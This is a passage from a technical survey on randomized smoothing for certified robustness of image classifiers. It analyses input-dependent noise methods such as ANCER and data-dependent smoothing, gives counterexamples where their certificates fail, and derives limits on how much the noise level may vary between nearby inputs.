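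Hong and Hong also certified images that an attacker had already changed by up to 16/255 per value, using σ₀ = 1.0. Accuracy at radius zero fell from 57% to 40% for their method and from 44% to 30% for isotropic smoothing, a relative loss of about 30% in both cases. At larger radii their method lost somewhat less. The test provides little information about the certificates, because a change of 16/255 in every value has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet, at or beyond the limit of what either method can certify.

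However, the generator takes the test image as input. In the published pseudocode, the prediction and certification procedures both start by computing μ and Σ from x, and neither checks that a perturbed image would get the same noise. Each input therefore has its own smoothed classifier, and the theorem compares x with x + δ only under the noise generated for x.

This probably also affects the size of the gains. The generator sees the clean image, so the offset map can carry information about the class that the noise would otherwise hide from the base classifier. Hong and Hong describe the offsets as moving an input toward the center of its class, which requires some information about that class. An offset shared by all images could not do this. The figures above therefore belong with those for noise chosen separately for each input and are not evidence of what a fixed shape can achieve.

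## Choosing the noise separately for each input

Hong and Hong trained a network to produce the noise for each image. A more direct method leaves the base classifier unchanged and, for each test image, searches for the noise that gives the largest certified region. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* does this with a single noise level σ per image. Eiras and colleagues' method, ANCER, extends the search to a separate noise level for each dimension.

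Both papers compute each region with the usual formulas, using the noise the search picked for x. As with Hong and Hong's generator, a perturbed image may get different noise, so the certificate holds for the deployed classifier only with a further argument. Both papers add a memory of past certificates to address this, but Súkeník and colleagues hold that input-dependent methods of this kind lack formal guarantees. The figures below therefore measure how large a region the search finds, and what they guarantee depends on that further argument.

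### Gradient ascent on the certified radius

The search starts from a reference level σ₀, normally the one used to train the base classifier. Let c_A be the class that the smoothed classifier returns at σ₀. This class stays fixed as σ varies. The best level for x is the σ that maximizes the radius R(σ) = σm(σ), where m(σ) is the margin of c_A over the most likely other class under noise of level σ. Since σ₀ is a candidate, the maximum is at least the radius at σ₀. A positive radius means that c_A is still the most likely class, so an exact solution would never change a prediction or shrink a certificate.

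Alfarra and colleagues approximate the solution with K steps of gradient ascent. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw n vectors η of standard normal noise and run the network on each x + ση.
2. Average the class probabilities that the network outputs, and take the two largest averages as p_A and p_B.
3. Compute R and its derivative with respect to σ.
4. Add 0.0001 times the derivative to σ.

Writing the noise as ση is known as the reparameterization trick. It makes σ an ordinary input to the computation, so backpropagation can give the derivative with respect to σ. The alternative is to draw ε from N(0, σ²I) and weight each output by the derivative of the log-density with respect to σ, (‖ε‖²/σ² − d)/σ, but this estimate has much higher variance. For a CIFAR-10 image, the term in brackets has a standard deviation of √(2d) ≈ 78. Dividing by σ = 0.25 raises this to more than 300, and the weight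 multiplies an output that lies between 0 and 1. With the reparameterization trick, however, the search requires gradients of the network, whereas standard smoothing requires only its predictions.

After the last search step, Cohen and colleagues' procedure certifies x at the final σ with new noisy copies. The search tends to select noise levels where the samples happened to be favorable, so a confidence bound based on those samples would be too optimistic. Certifying at eight levels and keeping the largest radius would raise the limit on the failure probability from 0.001 to 0.008.

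### Where the search ends up

The implementation differs from the stated objective in several ways. The published algorithm and code pick the top two classes again at every step, so the class they optimize for may not be c_A. Most experiments use only one noisy copy per step (n = 1). The search uses the network's output probabilities instead of the votes that the certificate counts.

The fourth departure is that the code clips the two probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, because Φ⁻¹ diverges near 0 and 1. Whenever the top output exceeds 0.98, the computed radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.98) ≈ 2.05σ. Its derivative with respect to σ is then 2.05 for every image, and σ rises by about 0.0002 in that step.

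For example, suppose x lies in the middle of a slab of class A, with a boundary at distance 1 on either side. The exact radius is σΦ⁻¹(2Φ(1/σ) − 1), which is 0.96 at σ = 0.25, 0.88 at σ = 0.43 and 0.48 at σ = 1. It approaches the true distance of 1 as σ goes to zero, but the limit from 100,000 samples makes very small σ useless, and the best σ in practice is around 0.3. The clipped objective equals 2.05σ while p_A is above 0.98, so it rises until σ = 0.43. The loss in radius is small here, but the smoothed classifier uses more noise than necessary.

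The objective may also have no maximum. A network that receives nearly pure noise still returns some class. If there are two classes and the network returns c_A with probability 0.6 at every high noise level, then R(σ) ≈ 0.25σ, which grows without bound. At such levels the smoothed classifier returns the same class for almost any image, so the search has reached the constant classifier from the discussion of ACR. Only the small step size and the limited number of steps keep σ in a sensible range.

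The published tables suggest that many images never reach a maximum. If an image has a clipped output at every step, its noise level after K steps is σ₀ + 0.000205K, and its radius is at most 3.81 times that noise level. One can therefore predict the number of steps after which the first certificates at a given radius should appear. The table compares this prediction with CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with SmoothAdv, Salman and colleagues' method of training on noisy, adversarially perturbed images.

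| Starting level σ₀ | Radius | Steps needed at constant drift | Certified accuracy just before | Certified accuracy just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.75 | 374 | 0.55% (300 steps) | 22.49% (400 steps) |
| 0.12 | 1.0 | 693 | 0.24% (600 steps) | 7.26% (700 steps) |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 380 | 0.28% (300 steps) | 8.37% (400 steps) |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 120 | 0.02% (100 steps) | 2.85% (200 steps) |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 440 | 0.05% (400 steps) | 1.02% (500 steps) |

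The certificates appear when constant drift predicts they will. In the first row, the noise level for more than a fifth of the test images had apparently climbed at the clipped rate for nearly all 400 steps. Alfarra and colleagues say results improve with K because more steps solve the objective better, but for these images K works more like a cap on the noise level.

A plain grid search over σ between 0 and 1, with the same budget of 200 network evaluations, did much worse than a single fixed σ. The search used either 200 levels with one sample each or fewer levels with up to ten samples each. A likely reason for the poor result is that R is proportional to σ, so one confident output at a high level outweighs reliable outputs at low levels. Gradient ascent avoids this mostly by staying close to σ₀, since 100 steps at the clipped rate move σ by only 0.02.

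### Results with one level per image, and training to match

For networks trained on noisy images in the style of Cohen and colleagues, the search raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.1% with a fixed σ to 47.8% at radius 0.5, and from 29.2% to 38.3% at radius 0.75. The best setting was chosen separately at each radius, from three noise levels for the fixed classifier and 27 combinations of σ₀ and K for the search. Having more settings to choose from matters little at radius 0.5, where the results for σ₀ = 0.25 differ by less than half a percentage point across all K.

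However, picking the best setting at each radius hides a loss of accuracy. Searching from σ₀ = 0.5 for 900 steps lowered accuracy at radius zero from 63.7% to 54.8%. An exact solution with the class held fixed would have left this accuracy almost unchanged, so the departures described above must have changed some predictions or caused abstentions. The SmoothAdv networks lost almost no accuracy.

Training the base classifier with per-image noise mostly removes this loss. Alfarra and colleagues store a noise level for every training image. Each epoch, they update it with one search step from the previous epoch's value, then train the network on copies of the image with that level of noise. On CIFAR-10 they trained with a fixed σ for 50 epochs and with per-image levels for another 150. On ImageNet they fine-tuned existing networks for 30 epochs. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10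 in percent, with 900 search steps wherever the level varies by image.

| Training and certification | R = 0 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 in both | 74.5 | 58.3 | 40.1 | 22.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-image level in certification only, from 0.25 | 67.2 | 62.9 | 47.5 | 22.6 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Per-image level in both, from 0.25 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 50.2 | 25.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
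| Fixed σ = 0.5 in both | 63.7 | 52.2 | 40.1 | 29.2 | 20.2 | 7.3 |
| Per-image level in certification only, from 0.5 | 54.8 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 38.2 | 27.6 | 7.4 |
| Per-image level in both, from 0.5 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 28.4 | 8.8 |

With matched training, the per-image classifier beats the fixed one at every radius in the table, including radius zero. This comparison is more convincing than the headline figures because each row is for a single setting.

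On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49.0% with a fixed σ, 53.6% with the search and 58.4% with matched training. For SmoothAdv networks, the figures were 54.6%, 57.4% and 58.8%. Matched training helped even less for MACER, a method by Zhai and colleagues that rewards large certified radii during training. On CIFAR-10, MACER's certified accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.3% with the search, and to 52.7% with matched training.

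The reported average certified radius (ACR) for the first CIFAR-10 comparison rose from 0.591 to 0.784, but 0.784 can't be the ACR of a single classifier. For any one classifier, ACR equals the area under its curve of certified accuracy. The tabulated curve already uses the best setting at every radius, and the area under it is at most about 0.71, even assuming that accuracy doesn't fall between the tabulated radii. The 0.5% of images still certified at radius 2.5 are too few to account for the difference. Presumably 0.784 is the average of each image's largest radius over several settings.

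### Optimizing an ellipsoid for each input

ANCER gives every dimension i of the input its own level σᵢ and maximizes the proxy radius, so that the ellipsoid has the largest volume. It also requires the ellipsoid to contain the best isotropic ball for the same image, whose radius is R_iso:

maximize m · (σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d), subject to m · min σᵢ ≥ R_iso.

The constraint is hard to enforce because the margin m depends on all the levels at once. Eiras and colleagues therefore solve a relaxed problem, adding a multiple of m · min σᵢ to the objective and requiring only that no σᵢ falls below the isotropic level. The search starts from the isotropic solution and takes 100 steps with Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable. Each step uses 100 noisy copies, and the code then raises any σᵢ that has dropped below its starting value, so ANCER can only increase the noise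 levels that the isotropic search chose.

The relaxation does not guarantee that the ellipsoid contains the isotropic ball, because the margin can fall as noise rises. Eiras and colleagues counted how often the largest ball inside the ANCER region was at least as large as those of the other methods. This held for 83% of CIFAR-10 images and 94% of ImageNet images with networks trained on plain noisy images, but for only 50% of CIFAR-10 images with MACER networks.

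The next table gives their main ℓ2 results. Certified accuracy is in percent and refers to the largest ball inside the region. The last column is the mean proxy radius, counting errors as zero.

| Dataset and training | Noise | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.5 | ACR | Mean proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | Fixed σ | 86 | 51 | 14 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| | One level per image | 82 | 62 | 24 | 1.117 | 1.117 |
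| | ANCER | 86 | 77 | 31 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | Fixed σ | 87 | 59 | 24 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| | One level per image | 88 | 66 | 17 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
| | ANCER | 84 | 67 | 15 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, noisy images | Fixed σ | 70 | 56 | 31 | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| | One level per image | 71 | 59 | 36 | 1.234 | 1.234 |
| | ANCER | 70 | 70 | 61 | 1.810 | 1.981 |

The gains are largest for the networks with the simplest training. With MACER, both per-image methods certify fewer images at radius 1.5 than a fixed σ does, although their ACR is higher.

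### Why the two baselines differ

At radius 0.5, the fixed-noise baseline certifies 40.1% of CIFAR-10 images in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* and 51% in the ANCER table, although both use a ResNet-18 and the same training method. Alfarra and colleagues trained the networks in the first paper for 200 epochs at noise levels of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5. For ANCER, Eiras and colleagues trained new networks for 120 epochs and added a noise level of 1.0. The added level explains why the ANCER baseline still certifies 6% of images at radius 2.0, while the other certifies none. It is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap at radius 0.5, because heavy noise performs poorly at that radius.

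The ImageNet figures are evidence of a further cause. Both papers certify the same downloaded networks at the same three noise levels, and both report an ACR of 1.098. Their baselines agree to within rounding at radii of 2.0 and above, where only σ = 1.0 can certify anything. At smaller radii, where several levels contribute, the ANCER baseline is higher, with 56% against 49.0% at radius 0.5 and 41% against 37.4% at radius 1.0. This pattern would arise if the ANCER table counted an image as certified whenever at least one of the networks certified it. No single network achieves the accuracy computed this way, and choosing the right network for each image would itself be a form of input-dependent noise.

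If this reading is correct, the values in all three rows for each training method are inflated, so the differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves. Súkeník and colleagues complain more generally that most work on input-dependent smoothing does not show that its comparisons are fair.

### Why a larger volume also gave a larger ball

ANCER maximizes the volume of the certified region, but it also enlarged the largest ball inside that region, which has radius m · min σᵢ, where m is the margin. Eiras and colleagues considered two explanations. ANCER's 100 additional steps might have raised min σᵢ by continuing an isotropic search that stopped too early, or the shape of the noise might have raised m. To separate the two, they ran the isotropic search for 100 more steps on SmoothAdv networks with σ₀ = 0.25 and compared both factors. The isotropic σ and ANCER's smallest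 σᵢ had similar distributions over the test images, while ANCER's margins were clearly larger. They conclude that the optimized noise is better aligned with the decision boundaries. The test matches the number of steps but probably not the number of samples, since the isotropic search normally uses one noisy copy per step and ANCER uses 100.

For Gaussian noise, an exact relation shows when extra noise raises the margin:

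∂p_A/∂(σᵢ²) = ½ ∂²p_A/∂xᵢ².

Slightly increasing the noise on dimension i raises p_A when p_A curves upward as a function of xᵢ. ANCER can find these dimensions for each image, while a single σ adds the same amount of noise to every dimension. In the images Eiras and colleagues show, the noise tends to be strongest on the background. For some images, the largest σᵢ is up to five times the smallest.

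This advantage depends on fitting the shape to each image. To test a shared shape, they averaged the optimized covariance matrices over the test images and used the result for every image, with SmoothAdv networks and σ₀ = 1.0. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 21%, compared with 35% for a fixed isotropic σ and 41% for ANCER. The mean proxy radius was 0.379, compared with 0.565 for the fixed isotropic σ and 0.992 for ANCER. The comparison does not isolate shape, because the averaged matrix may also add too much noise for many images. It shows, however, that ANCER's gains do not carry over to a fixed Σ, the case where the ellipsoid certificate needs no further argument.

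### ℓ1 certificates and run times

The same searches work for uniform noise on a box, with the half-width λ in place of σ. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 was 75% with a fixed λ, 82% with one λ per image and 84% with ANCER. The ACRs were 0.775, 0.946 and 0.980, in the same order. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at that radius was 67%, 70% and 70% for the same three methods, and the ACRs were 0.683, 0.729 and 0.730.

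On ImageNet, the isotropic search raised accuracy at radius 1.0 from 0% to 46%, although it raised the ACR by less than 0.05. The fixed classifier's certificates probably ended just short of 1.0, so a slightly wider box was enough to reach that radius. ANCER still certified a much larger volume there, with a mean proxy radius of 1.513 against 0.729 for one λ per image.

The search adds little to the time needed to certify an image, because the 100,000 certification samples dominate. Eiras and colleagues report these averages per image on one graphics card:

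| Network and dataset | Fixed noise | One level per image | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.6 s | 1.8 s | 2.7 s |
| WideResNet-40, CIFAR-10 (ℓ1) | 7.4 s | 9.5 s | 11.5 s |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 109.5 s | 136.0 s | 147.0 s |

A classifier with fixed noise can predict from far fewer samples than a certificate requires. In the memory-based scheme that both papers use, prediction and certification are the same procedure, so every prediction takes the full time in the table. Eiras and colleagues therefore recommend ANCER for offline use, where response time is not critical.

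## Why a certificate computed at one input can be false

Write g(x; s) for the class that wins the vote at x under noise of level s. For any fixed s this is an ordinary smoothed classifier, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers it. A classifier with input-dependent noise first computes σ(x) and then takes the vote at that level, so it returns g(x; σ(x)). The calculation at an input x₀ proves that

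g(x₀ + δ; σ(x₀)) = A for every ‖δ‖ < σ(x₀)m.

A user of the deployed classifier needs

g(x₀ + δ; σ(x₀ + δ)) = A for the same δ.

The two statements differ only in the noise level. The second follows from the first if σ takes the same value throughout the ball, or if the different levels produce the same predicted class. The calculation at x₀ checks neither condition. Taking more samples does not help, because the problem remains even when p_A and p_B are known exactly. The failure probability α covers only errors in estimating them.

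### The step that fails in each proof

The half-space proof compares the noise densities around x₀ and x₁ = x₀ + δ, and the worst f has a flat boundary only because both densities have the same noise level. With unequal levels, the quadratic terms in the two log-densities no longer cancel. Súkeník and colleagues showed that if the noise is weaker at x₁ than at x₀, the worst f returns B inside a ball centered beyond x₁ on the line from x₀ through x₁. If the noise is stronger at x₁, the worst f returns B everywhere outside a ball centered on that line, on the opposite side of x₀ from x₁. As the two levels approach each other, the center moves off to infinity and the surface of the ball flattens into the boundary of the half-space. The standard proof therefore fails at the step claiming that the half-space classifier is the worst f, since other base classifiers with the same p_A give A a lower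 probability at x₁.

The Lipschitz proof bounds how fast the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes as the input moves with σ fixed. In the deployed classifier, moving the input from x₀ to x₁ also changes the noise level from σ(x₀) to σ(x₁), and the bound of ‖δ‖/σ(x₀) does not cover the effect of this second change on the score. The change of variables for anisotropic noise has the same gap, because when the matrix A depends on the input, x₀ and x₁ belong to different rescaled problems with different base classifiers.

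The error can only make the claimed region too large. Súkeník and colleagues prove that p_A at x₀ never supports a larger radius than the constant-noise formula gives, however σ varies elsewhere. Their argument takes f to be the half-space classifier from the standard proof. Smoothing doesn't move this classifier's flat boundary at any noise level, so the smoothed classifier assigns every point x₁ just beyond it to B, regardless of σ(x₁). A corrected certificate can therefore keep the radius σ(x₀)m or reduce it, but can't enlarge it without more information about f.

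### A counterexample on a line

Let the input be a single number, and let f return B on the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 and A everywhere else. The table gives exact probabilities, so there is no sampling error.

| Input | Noise level | Probability of A | Probability of B | Winner | Radius from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | A | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.920 | 0.080 | A | 1.41 |
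| 1 | 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.683 | B | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | A | 0.90 |

Suppose that σ(0) = 1 and σ(1) = 0.1. At x = 0 the classifier returns A and reports a certified radius of 1.66. At x = 1, which is inside that radius, it returns B, so the certificate is false.

The theorem holds for the classifier that uses σ = 1 everywhere, which returns A at x = 1, as the second row shows. That classifier returns A at every input, because the interval never receives more than 8% of such wide noise. The certificate can fail when σ depends on the input because the Lipschitz proof limits how much the transformed score of A changes when the input moves at fixed σ, but not how much it changes when σ does. Moving from 0 to 1 at σ = 1 lowers the score from 1.66 to 1.41, a drop of 0.25, which is within the proof's limit of 1. Reducing σ at x = 1 from 1 to 0.1 then lowers the score by another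 1.88, to −0.48.

The interval in this example is close to the worst possible. For these two noise levels and a budget of 4.8% for B, the formula of Súkeník and colleagues gives a worst-case interval from 0.909 to 1.111, where B has a probability of 0.685 at x = 1. If the classifier used σ = 0.1 at every input other than 0, a p_A of 0.952 at 0 would support a radius of only about 0.46. Beyond that distance, an interval that contains 4.8% of the wide noise around 0 can contain half of the narrow noise around the neighbor.

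The certificate can also be false when a neighboring input gets more noise. Let f return A between −1 and 1 and B outside. At x = 0 with σ = 0.3, p_A is 0.999 and the formula gives a radius of 0.94. At x = 0.1, which is inside that radius, let σ = 2. Most of the noise then falls outside the interval, so A has a probability of only 0.38 and the smoothed classifier returns B.

Such a certificate can still be true. If f has one straight boundary, smoothing doesn't move it, and σ(x)m is the true distance to the boundary at every noise level. The certified radius is then exactly right, although the proof is still invalid. A certificate can be false only if the smoothed prediction depends on the noise level, as it can when f has a small pocket of B inside a large region of A.

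### Fixing the class from a reference level

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* keeps the class c_A from the reference level σ₀ fixed during the search. This seems to exclude such conflicts, because the noise level can then never change the prediction at the input being certified.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose σ₀ = 0.1 and the search covers noise levels from 0.1 to 1. At x = 0 the reference class is A, whose radius grows from 0.90 at σ = 0.1 to 1.66 at σ = 1, so the search selects σ = 1. At x = 1 the reference class is B, whose radius shrinks from 0.05 at σ = 0.1 to zero by σ = 0.15, so the search selects σ = 0.1. The search rule therefore produces the same noise levels, and the same conflict, as the counterexample.

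At every input, an exact search returns the class that won at σ₀. The deployed classifier is therefore the ordinary smoothed classifier with constant noise σ₀, and the search changes only the radius it reports. The sound certificate for this classifier uses the radius at σ₀. In the example, the classifier switches from A to B at a distance of about 0.907. The formula at σ₀ = 0.1 gives a radius of 0.90 with exact probabilities, or 0.38 with 100,000 samples, and both are correct. The radius of 1.66 is nearly twice the true distance because it belongs to the classifier with σ = 1, which is not deployed.

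Without the rule, the search at x = 1 would compare a radius of 0.05 for B with one of 1.41 for A, choose σ = 1 and return A. This would remove the conflict, but only because the classifier would no longer predict class B. The rule protects accuracy, but it lets two neighboring inputs keep different classes while one of them has a large certified radius.

The published code does not keep the class fixed, so its deployed classifier is not quite the σ₀ classifier either, and neither radius applies to it without further proof.

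### The dispute over published certificates

Alfarra and colleagues write that the data-dependent classifier "can not be directly certified" by the standard algorithms, because inputs inside the certified region get their own σ. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for ANCER. Both papers present their results as those of the classifier with a memory of earlier certificates.

The first version of *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* apparently lacked this repair, since Súkeník and colleagues credit a later version with pointing out the issue. They reviewed four works on input-dependent noise from 2020 and 2021 and concluded that the results claimed in three of them are mathematically invalid and "not trustworthy". The three are the two just named and Insta-RS, a method by Chen and colleagues.

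Súkeník and colleagues prove part of this verdict. They show that their worst cases still apply when σ is chosen from averaged output probabilities instead of votes, as in the three methods, because averaging and counting votes give the same result for a network whose outputs are always 0 or 1. They then give a counterexample in two dimensions, where f returns one class inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin and another class outside it. At the point (50, 0), the radius from the formula keeps growing with σ and is already about 183 at σ = 50. At the origin, a search that starts from σ₀ = 0.25 reduces the noise and returns the class of the disc. The certificate at (50, 0) is false because the origin is only 50 away and gets a different class.

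This example shows that the method is not valid in general, but its settings are far from the published ones. Súkeník and colleagues partly concede this, calling the example a bit extreme. With 100,000 samples, certifying a radius above 50 requires a noise level of at least 13. At the clipped rate of about 0.0002 per step, the search would need around 63,000 steps to reach that level, while the experiments used at most 900.

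For real images, the argument is one of plausibility. In thousands of dimensions, a difference of a few percent between the noise levels at two inputs is enough to rule out any certificate between them. The level that the search finds depends on the network, the starting level, the number of steps, the step size and the random draws, and each step usually uses a single noisy copy of the input. Súkeník and colleagues find it hard to believe that such a procedure gives nearly equal levels to all inputs in a ball. Two runs on the same image can even end at different levels, in which case σ(x) is not a function of x.

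The clipping in the code weakens the criticism for some images. If the outputs for two nearby images are clipped at every step, both images end at the same level regardless of the noise drawn, and the certificate between them holds. Many of the CIFAR-10 images with the largest radii seem to be of this type, but nobody has shown that all their neighbors are too. The criticism still fully applies to images near a class boundary.

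The case against Insta-RS is similar. It tests a grid of noise levels from several starting points, with 500 noisy copies at each. With the largest step size, adjacent levels have a ratio of at most 0.97. On ImageNet, this rules out a certificate even between two inputs that land on adjacent levels. However, the method draws its step sizes at random and can use smaller ones, which weakens the objection, as Súkeník and colleagues acknowledge.

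The critique therefore invalidates the proofs behind these methods, but it does not show that any particular published radius is wrong. Without a proof, a radius is an empirical estimate of robustness, which certificates were meant to replace.

### Noise fixed from the clean input

Hong and colleagues take the opposite position in their 2025 paper on asymmetric noise. Their most successful variant generates a map of noise levels σ(x) and a map of offsets μ(x) from each image. They agree that earlier methods have a problem because the noise changes between x and x + δ. They argue that the noise in their own method depends only on the clean input x and stays the same for every perturbed version of it, so their certificates remain sound without a memory.

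The supporting theorem is that if f returns class A with probability at least p_A on x + σ(x)ε + μ(x), and any other class with probability at most p_B, then g(x + δ) = A for every δ inside the ellipsoid computed from σ(x). The proof uses the change of variables for a fixed noise shape. The printed version mistakenly rescales the image along with the noise, but the correct transformation from the fixed-shape case gives the same result. The theorem holds for the classifier that uses the noise scale σ(x) and offset μ(x) computed at x for every input.

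The difficulty is that the proof uses g(x + δ) to mean a vote around x + δ with the noise computed from x, so its value depends on x and δ separately, not only on their sum. In the one-dimensional example, the vote at 1 uses σ = 0.1 and returns B if 1 is the clean input, but it uses σ = 1 and returns A if the clean input is 0 and the perturbation is 1. A classifier that receives only the number 1 can't return both A and B.

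At deployment, a defender receives one image and does not know whether anyone has changed it. Computing σ(x) requires the clean image x, and a defender who had x could classify it directly. The published prediction algorithm generates noise from the image it receives and then counts votes. On an attacked image, it therefore uses σ(x + δ) and μ(x + δ), which is the situation that Hong and colleagues identify as the flaw in earlier work.

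Certifying the received image does not help either. Suppose the clean input in the example is 1 and the attacker moves it to 0. The classifier returns B at 1, but at 0 it returns A and reports a radius of 1.66. The ball of that radius around 0 contains the clean input, so the certificate wrongly implies that the attack did not change the prediction.

Hong and colleagues also argue that randomized smoothing always depends on the clean input, since it estimates the class probabilities there. In the standard method, an evaluator does need the clean image to compute the certified radius, but the classifier can give the guaranteed answer on x + δ without it because σ is a constant in the program. Input-dependent noise removes this property.

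In some settings a trusted clean copy exists, such as a stored reference photograph of each person a door camera should recognize. The operator could then fix one noise shape for each reference. The system would still need a rule for matching each incoming image to a reference, and an attacker could target that rule, so the guarantee would have to cover it too.

With an offset map μ(x), the formula can give a large radius even when the deployed system is no more robust than an undefended classifier k. Suppose each class has its own pattern of +1 and −1 values, and the generator sets μ(x) to the pattern of the class k(x). The base classifier f ignores the image and returns the class whose pattern is closest to what it receives. For CIFAR-10, two random patterns differ in about half of the 3,072 values and lie about 78 apart, so noise with σ = 1 almost never makes f confuse them. All 100,000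 samples then agree, and the formula gives a radius of 3.81 for every image. If k is 95% accurate, the certified accuracy is 95% at every radius up to 3.81.

All conditions of the theorem hold in this construction. For a fixed clean x, the offset is a constant that makes f return the same class for any image, so the fixed classifier really is that robust. But the deployed system returns k(x), so any small perturbation that fools k also fools the system. There is no sign that the trained generators do anything so crude. However, Hong and colleagues report that their generator learns large offsets to compensate for strong noise, and their certified accuracy on MNIST digits falls only from 99% at radius zero to 97% at radius 2.25. Both results would be expected if the offsets carried some information about the class, though neither proves that they do.

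### Three claims behind one radius

The disagreement is easier to settle once we separate three claims that a certified radius can express.

The narrowest claim is that if the noise chosen for x₀ were used at every input, the resulting smoothed classifier's prediction would not change within radius R of x₀. The formula proves this for every method discussed so far, up to the failure probability α. The theorem of Hong and colleagues is a claim of this type. In the one-dimensional example, the radius of 1.66 at x = 0 is correct in this sense.

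The claim that matters for security is that the deployed program returns the same class for x₀ + δ as for x₀. In the example, this claim is false for R = 1.66. Proving such a claim requires a further argument about σ at the neighboring inputs, and one can refute it by finding a single input in the region for which the program returns a different class.

A radius can also measure how robust a model could be. The largest radius over all noise levels is an upper limit on what input-dependent noise could certify from the votes at that image, since no repair can exceed the constant-noise formula at the level it uses. The tables for *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* and ANCER therefore show how much room for improvement a single noise level leaves, even to a reader who rejects their use of memory. When the generator also supplies an offset, the radius no longer measures this, because part of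 the apparent robustness may come from a generator that has already classified the image.

Published comparisons mix these claims in one column. The largest gain that Hong and colleagues report is 182.6%, from 23% to 65% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25. The 65% applies to a separate fixed classifier for each clean image. The 23% comes from a 2021 method by Wang and colleagues that keeps every certified ball inside a region where the noise level is constant. This reduces the certified radius but makes the certificate apply to the system in use.

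## How much the noise level may vary between nearby inputs

A certificate for a classifier with input-dependent noise needs some guarantee about the noise levels at neighboring inputs. One way is to make σ(x) change so slowly that nearby inputs receive almost the same level. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) calculated that, for images, σ(x) can vary by at most a few percent within the certified region, and that this limit shrinks as the number of dimensions d grows. They then built a certificate that respects the limit and tested it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

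### The worst base classifier for two noise levels

Suppose that x₀ gets noise of level σ₀ and that another input x₁, at distance a, gets σ₁. As before, the worst f spends its budget of 1 − p_A on the points z where the noise density around x₁ is highest relative to the density around x₀. The logarithm of that ratio is

‖z − x₀‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x₁‖²/(2σ₁²) + d log(σ₀/σ₁).

For unequal levels, the sphere from the previous section bounds B's region, which lies inside it if σ₁ < σ₀ and outside it if σ₁ > σ₀. Its center is

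x₀ + [σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)] (x₁ − x₀).

With σ₀ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 0.49, the sphere's center is about 25 times as far from x₀ as x₁ is. For a perturbation of length 1, the sphere is almost flat between the two inputs, but it curves strongly over the distance of about 28 between a CIFAR-10 image and its noisy copies.

No closed formula exists for the probability that Gaussian noise lands in a ball, but statistical software can compute it. The squared distance from a standard normal vector to a fixed point follows the non-central chi-squared distribution. Write F(t; λ) for the probability that this squared distance is at most t when the fixed point lies √λ from the mean. For σ₁ < σ₀, the test of whether the certificate at x₀ covers x₁ is as follows:

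1. Set λ₀ = a²σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)² and find the t for which F(t; λ₀) = 1 − p_A. The ball of radius σ₀√t then uses up B's budget exactly.
2. Set λ₁ = a²σ₁²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)² and compute ξ = F(tσ₀²/σ₁²; λ₁), the probability of B around x₁.
3. The certificate covers x₁ if ξ < ½.

For σ₁ > σ₀ the ball belongs to A, so t solves F(t; λ₀) = p_A and ξ = 1 − F(tσ₀²/σ₁²; λ₁). The paper's formula for the radius of this second ball has the wrong sign, but the test does not use it because p_A fixes the radius. The test is exact. If ξ > ½, some base classifier with the same p_A makes the smoothed classifier return B at x₁.

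### Why the limit tightens with dimension

Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of only about σ/√2, so the noisy copies of an image lie near a thin spherical shell around it. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, the shell has a radius of 27.7 and the noise length has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Lowering σ by 5%, to 0.475, shrinks the radius to 26.3, a shift of about four standard deviations.

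A simple base classifier can tell these two shells apart. Suppose f returns B within 26.6 of x₀ and A everywhere else. At σ = 0.5, f returns A on 99.9% of the noisy copies of x₀, and the standard formula gives a certified radius of 1.54. At σ = 0.475, the same f returns B on 81% of the noisy copies of x₀, so the smoothed prediction changes from A to B even though the input has not been perturbed.

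A relative change ε in the noise level σ moves the shell where the noise concentrates by εσ√d, or ε√(2d) standard deviations of the noise norm. The old and new shells separate once ε is well above 1/√d, which is 1.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.23% for an ImageNet image with 256 × 256 pixels. The threshold falls as d grows because the noise vector consists of d independent draws from a one-dimensional normal distribution, and more draws make it easier to tell which of two values of σ produced them.

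Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) proved in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* that this scaling holds for the best possible way to distinguish the two. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, so it limits how much the votes of any f can differ. For two isotropic Gaussians with the same center, it is between 1/100 and 3/2 times the smaller of 1 and √d · |σ₁²/σ₀² − 1|. These constants are too far apart to provide a usable threshold, but the upper bound guarantees that relative changes in variance far below 1/√d barely affect any base classifier's votes.

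The same problem arises with a different proof technique. Súkeník and colleagues also extended Li and colleagues' earlier certificate, which uses the Rényi divergence, another measure of how different two distributions are. If the two noise levels differ, this divergence grows in proportion to d even when x₁ = x₀.
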